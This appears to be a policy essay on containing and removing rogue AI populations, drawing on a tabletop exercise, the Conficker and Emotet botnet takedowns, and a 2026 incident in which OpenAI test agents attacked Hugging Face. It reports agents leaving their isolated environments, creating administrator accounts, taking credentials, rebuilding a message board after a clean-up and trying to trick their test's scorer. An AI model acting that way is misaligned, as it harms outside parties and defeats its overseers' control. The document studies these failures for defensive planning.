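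Before they knew who was responsible, the players struggled to choose a response. If China had launched the attack, they wanted to deter it from further action, for example near Taiwan. If a rogue AI had, they wanted China's help to lock down networks. They thought it would be very hard to do both. Some measures made sense in either case, such as strengthening the defences of critical infrastructure and isolating data centres that the attacker might have compromised. Isolation therefore has an advantage over the more drastic options, because responders can begin it before they identify the attacker.

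Once the players knew they were facing an AI, they wanted to counterattack but didn't know how. Their ideas ranged from isolating one infected data centre to using electromagnetic pulse weapons. They said the United States had no plan for finding and shutting down compromised systems, and no means of carrying one out. Players also wanted secure communications, a private channel to China, and captured versions of the AI to study. Many thought an effective response might be nearly impossible after the agents had spread so far.

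That pessimism partly reflects the design of the exercise. The agents had spread worldwide before anyone identified them, so the exercise provides no evidence about whether responding early, when there were only a few copies, would work.

### What botnet removals left behind

The closest precedents for removing a rogue AI population are botnet removals, and two well-known ones went wrong in different ways.

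Conficker, a worm that infected millions of Windows computers, began spreading in November 2008. Every day, infected machines looked for instructions at a new list of web addresses. A group of companies and researchers worked out the lists in advance and registered the addresses, so the machines contacted the group instead of the worm's creators. The creators then released a version that generated 50,000 addresses a day instead of 250, and the group persuaded registries around the world to block those as well. The creators still reached some machines with an update that passed directly from one infected machine to another, but they later abandoned the worm.

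Isolation largely worked, but eradication didn't. Six years later, nearly a million computers were still infected, and the number had fallen mainly because people replaced old systems. The remaining infections did little further harm because Conficker could get new instructions only from its authors. A rogue AI might not need instructions from anyone, so cutting it off from its makers would achieve much less.

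Emotet, which began in 2014 as a program for stealing bank details, later gave other criminals access to the computers it infected. In January 2021, police in eight countries took over its control servers and redirected the infected machines to their own servers. They then sent those machines an update that made Emotet uninstall itself in April. This was close to eradication, and it was possible because Emotet accepted commands from whoever controlled its servers.

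Emotet came back in November 2021, when another botnet, TrickBot, installed a new version on computers it had already infected. The police had removed the old version from infected machines, but people who could rebuild the program were still free and could distribute it through TrickBot. As with the screwworm's return from South America, removing the population didn't help for long while new arrivals could still come in. A rogue AI could start again from a single stored copy of its weights, and if the model were openly available, anyone could supply one.

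### How the Hugging Face incident ended

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 tested how quickly people notice and stop AI agents that exceed their instructions. OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report* calls it the first known case of a group of automated agents acting offensively without authorisation. Greenblatt (2026) reports in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* that about 1,200 agents used an unauthorised message board, although each was supposed to work in its own isolated environment. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), about 700 of them took part in the attack.

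Hugging Face detected the intrusion itself. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, attributed the attack to an autonomous AI system and said that the company had found and analysed the attack "largely with AI of our own". The disclosure didn't name the system's developer. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, but only as a customer asking whether its data was safe.

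On 19 July OpenAI began investigating after an alert about unusual activity on its own systems. The next day it found Hugging Face credentials among files that its agents had stored, and the two companies realised that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI stopped the tests, disabled 311 storage areas that the agents had used for messages and deleted 22 administrator accounts that they had created. It also restricted network access, wiped the machines it knew the agents had compromised and began rebuilding the affected systems. By 23 July it had shut down all reported work with that family of models and locked their weights. On 29 July it found and shut down one more version, which had been handling little traffic.

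That is isolation followed by removal, and it worked because the agents depended on models that OpenAI hosted. Shutting down those models stopped every agent at once, however many there were. But OpenAI took six days to find the last version, even though it was searching its own computers. A search of other people's computers in many countries would presumably miss far more.

An earlier clean-up had failed. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the agents' activity crashed an internal service on 4 July. Security staff removed exposed credentials and rebuilt the service, which incidentally wiped the agents' message board. The company then resumed the tests, and by 8 July agents had built a new board. Another team had noticed agents using the board in late May, but the people in charge of the July response didn't know about it. According to Axios' *OpenAI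 saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026), the May sighting was one of several warnings that OpenAI missed or failed to act on.

In Gruetzemacher's terms, the security team reset a circuit breaker when it should have verified that the threat was gone. But his categories don't fit the case neatly. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) spent six days at OpenAI as outside investigators for *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*. Greenblatt wrote in a summary that the agents were trying to trick the program that scored their test. They worked around each obstacle as an adversary would, though they weren't seeking freedom. Responders who first ask whether a system is trying to escape could misclassify such cases. It would be safer to ask whether the system adapts when people try to stop it, and to treat it as an adversary if it does.

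OpenAI has since adopted rules that resemble circuit breakers. CyberScoop reports that staff will receive alerts within 30 minutes of a detected problem, and that work will pause automatically if nobody resolves it. In this incident, 68 days passed between the first message on the board and the alert that led to the full investigation. These agents weren't multiplying by themselves, but a single rogue copy that doubled every four days would have about 131,000 descendants after 68 days. Faster detection could therefore matter more than any of RAND's last resorts.

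### Which strategy fits which stage

Gruetzemacher describes a short period after a capable system escapes when it still depends on computers that people can identify. Eradication is easiest at that stage, and containment would achieve nothing because computers are still too plentiful.

He contrasts this with a swarm of less capable agents spread across cloud computers and household devices. Such a swarm would be hard to eradicate because it would be so widespread and its agents could keep replacing themselves. Defenders would have to remove the most evasive agents faster than those agents could copy themselves, unless the agents depended on cooperation and defenders could keep them below their critical population size.

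The hardest case is a capable AI entrenched in systems people rely on. Removing it could mean shutting those systems down, so responders might have to contain it while they looked for a safer method. They would be doing so for lack of an acceptable alternative, with no reason to expect its copies to restrain one another.

| Stage | Isolation | Eradication | Containment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before release | Test systems away from outside networks, and pause tests automatically when monitoring finds a problem. | Protect the weights, control who can start copies, and keep records that would help identify escaped ones. | Has nothing to offer, since there is no population to hold. |
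| A few copies | Disconnect the affected data centre and accounts at once, even before finding out who is responsible. | Shut down every copy, rebuild compromised machines, and don't resume work until repeated searches find nothing. | Spare ordinary copies to slow evasive ones. This would fail while computers are plentiful. |
| Many copies | Cut off infected parts of networks and repair the weaknesses that let copies spread. | Remove the most evasive copies faster than they multiply, and keep hunting survivors. | Remove only enough copies to keep the number steady. This could help only if copies compete for scarce computers and don't share methods of evasion. |
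| Entrenched | Move essential services to separate systems, and restrict what the AI can reach. | Shut down or replace the infrastructure if the AI is more dangerous than the shutdown. Otherwise prepare a safer method. | Tolerate what people can't yet remove, limit the harm, and watch for growth. |
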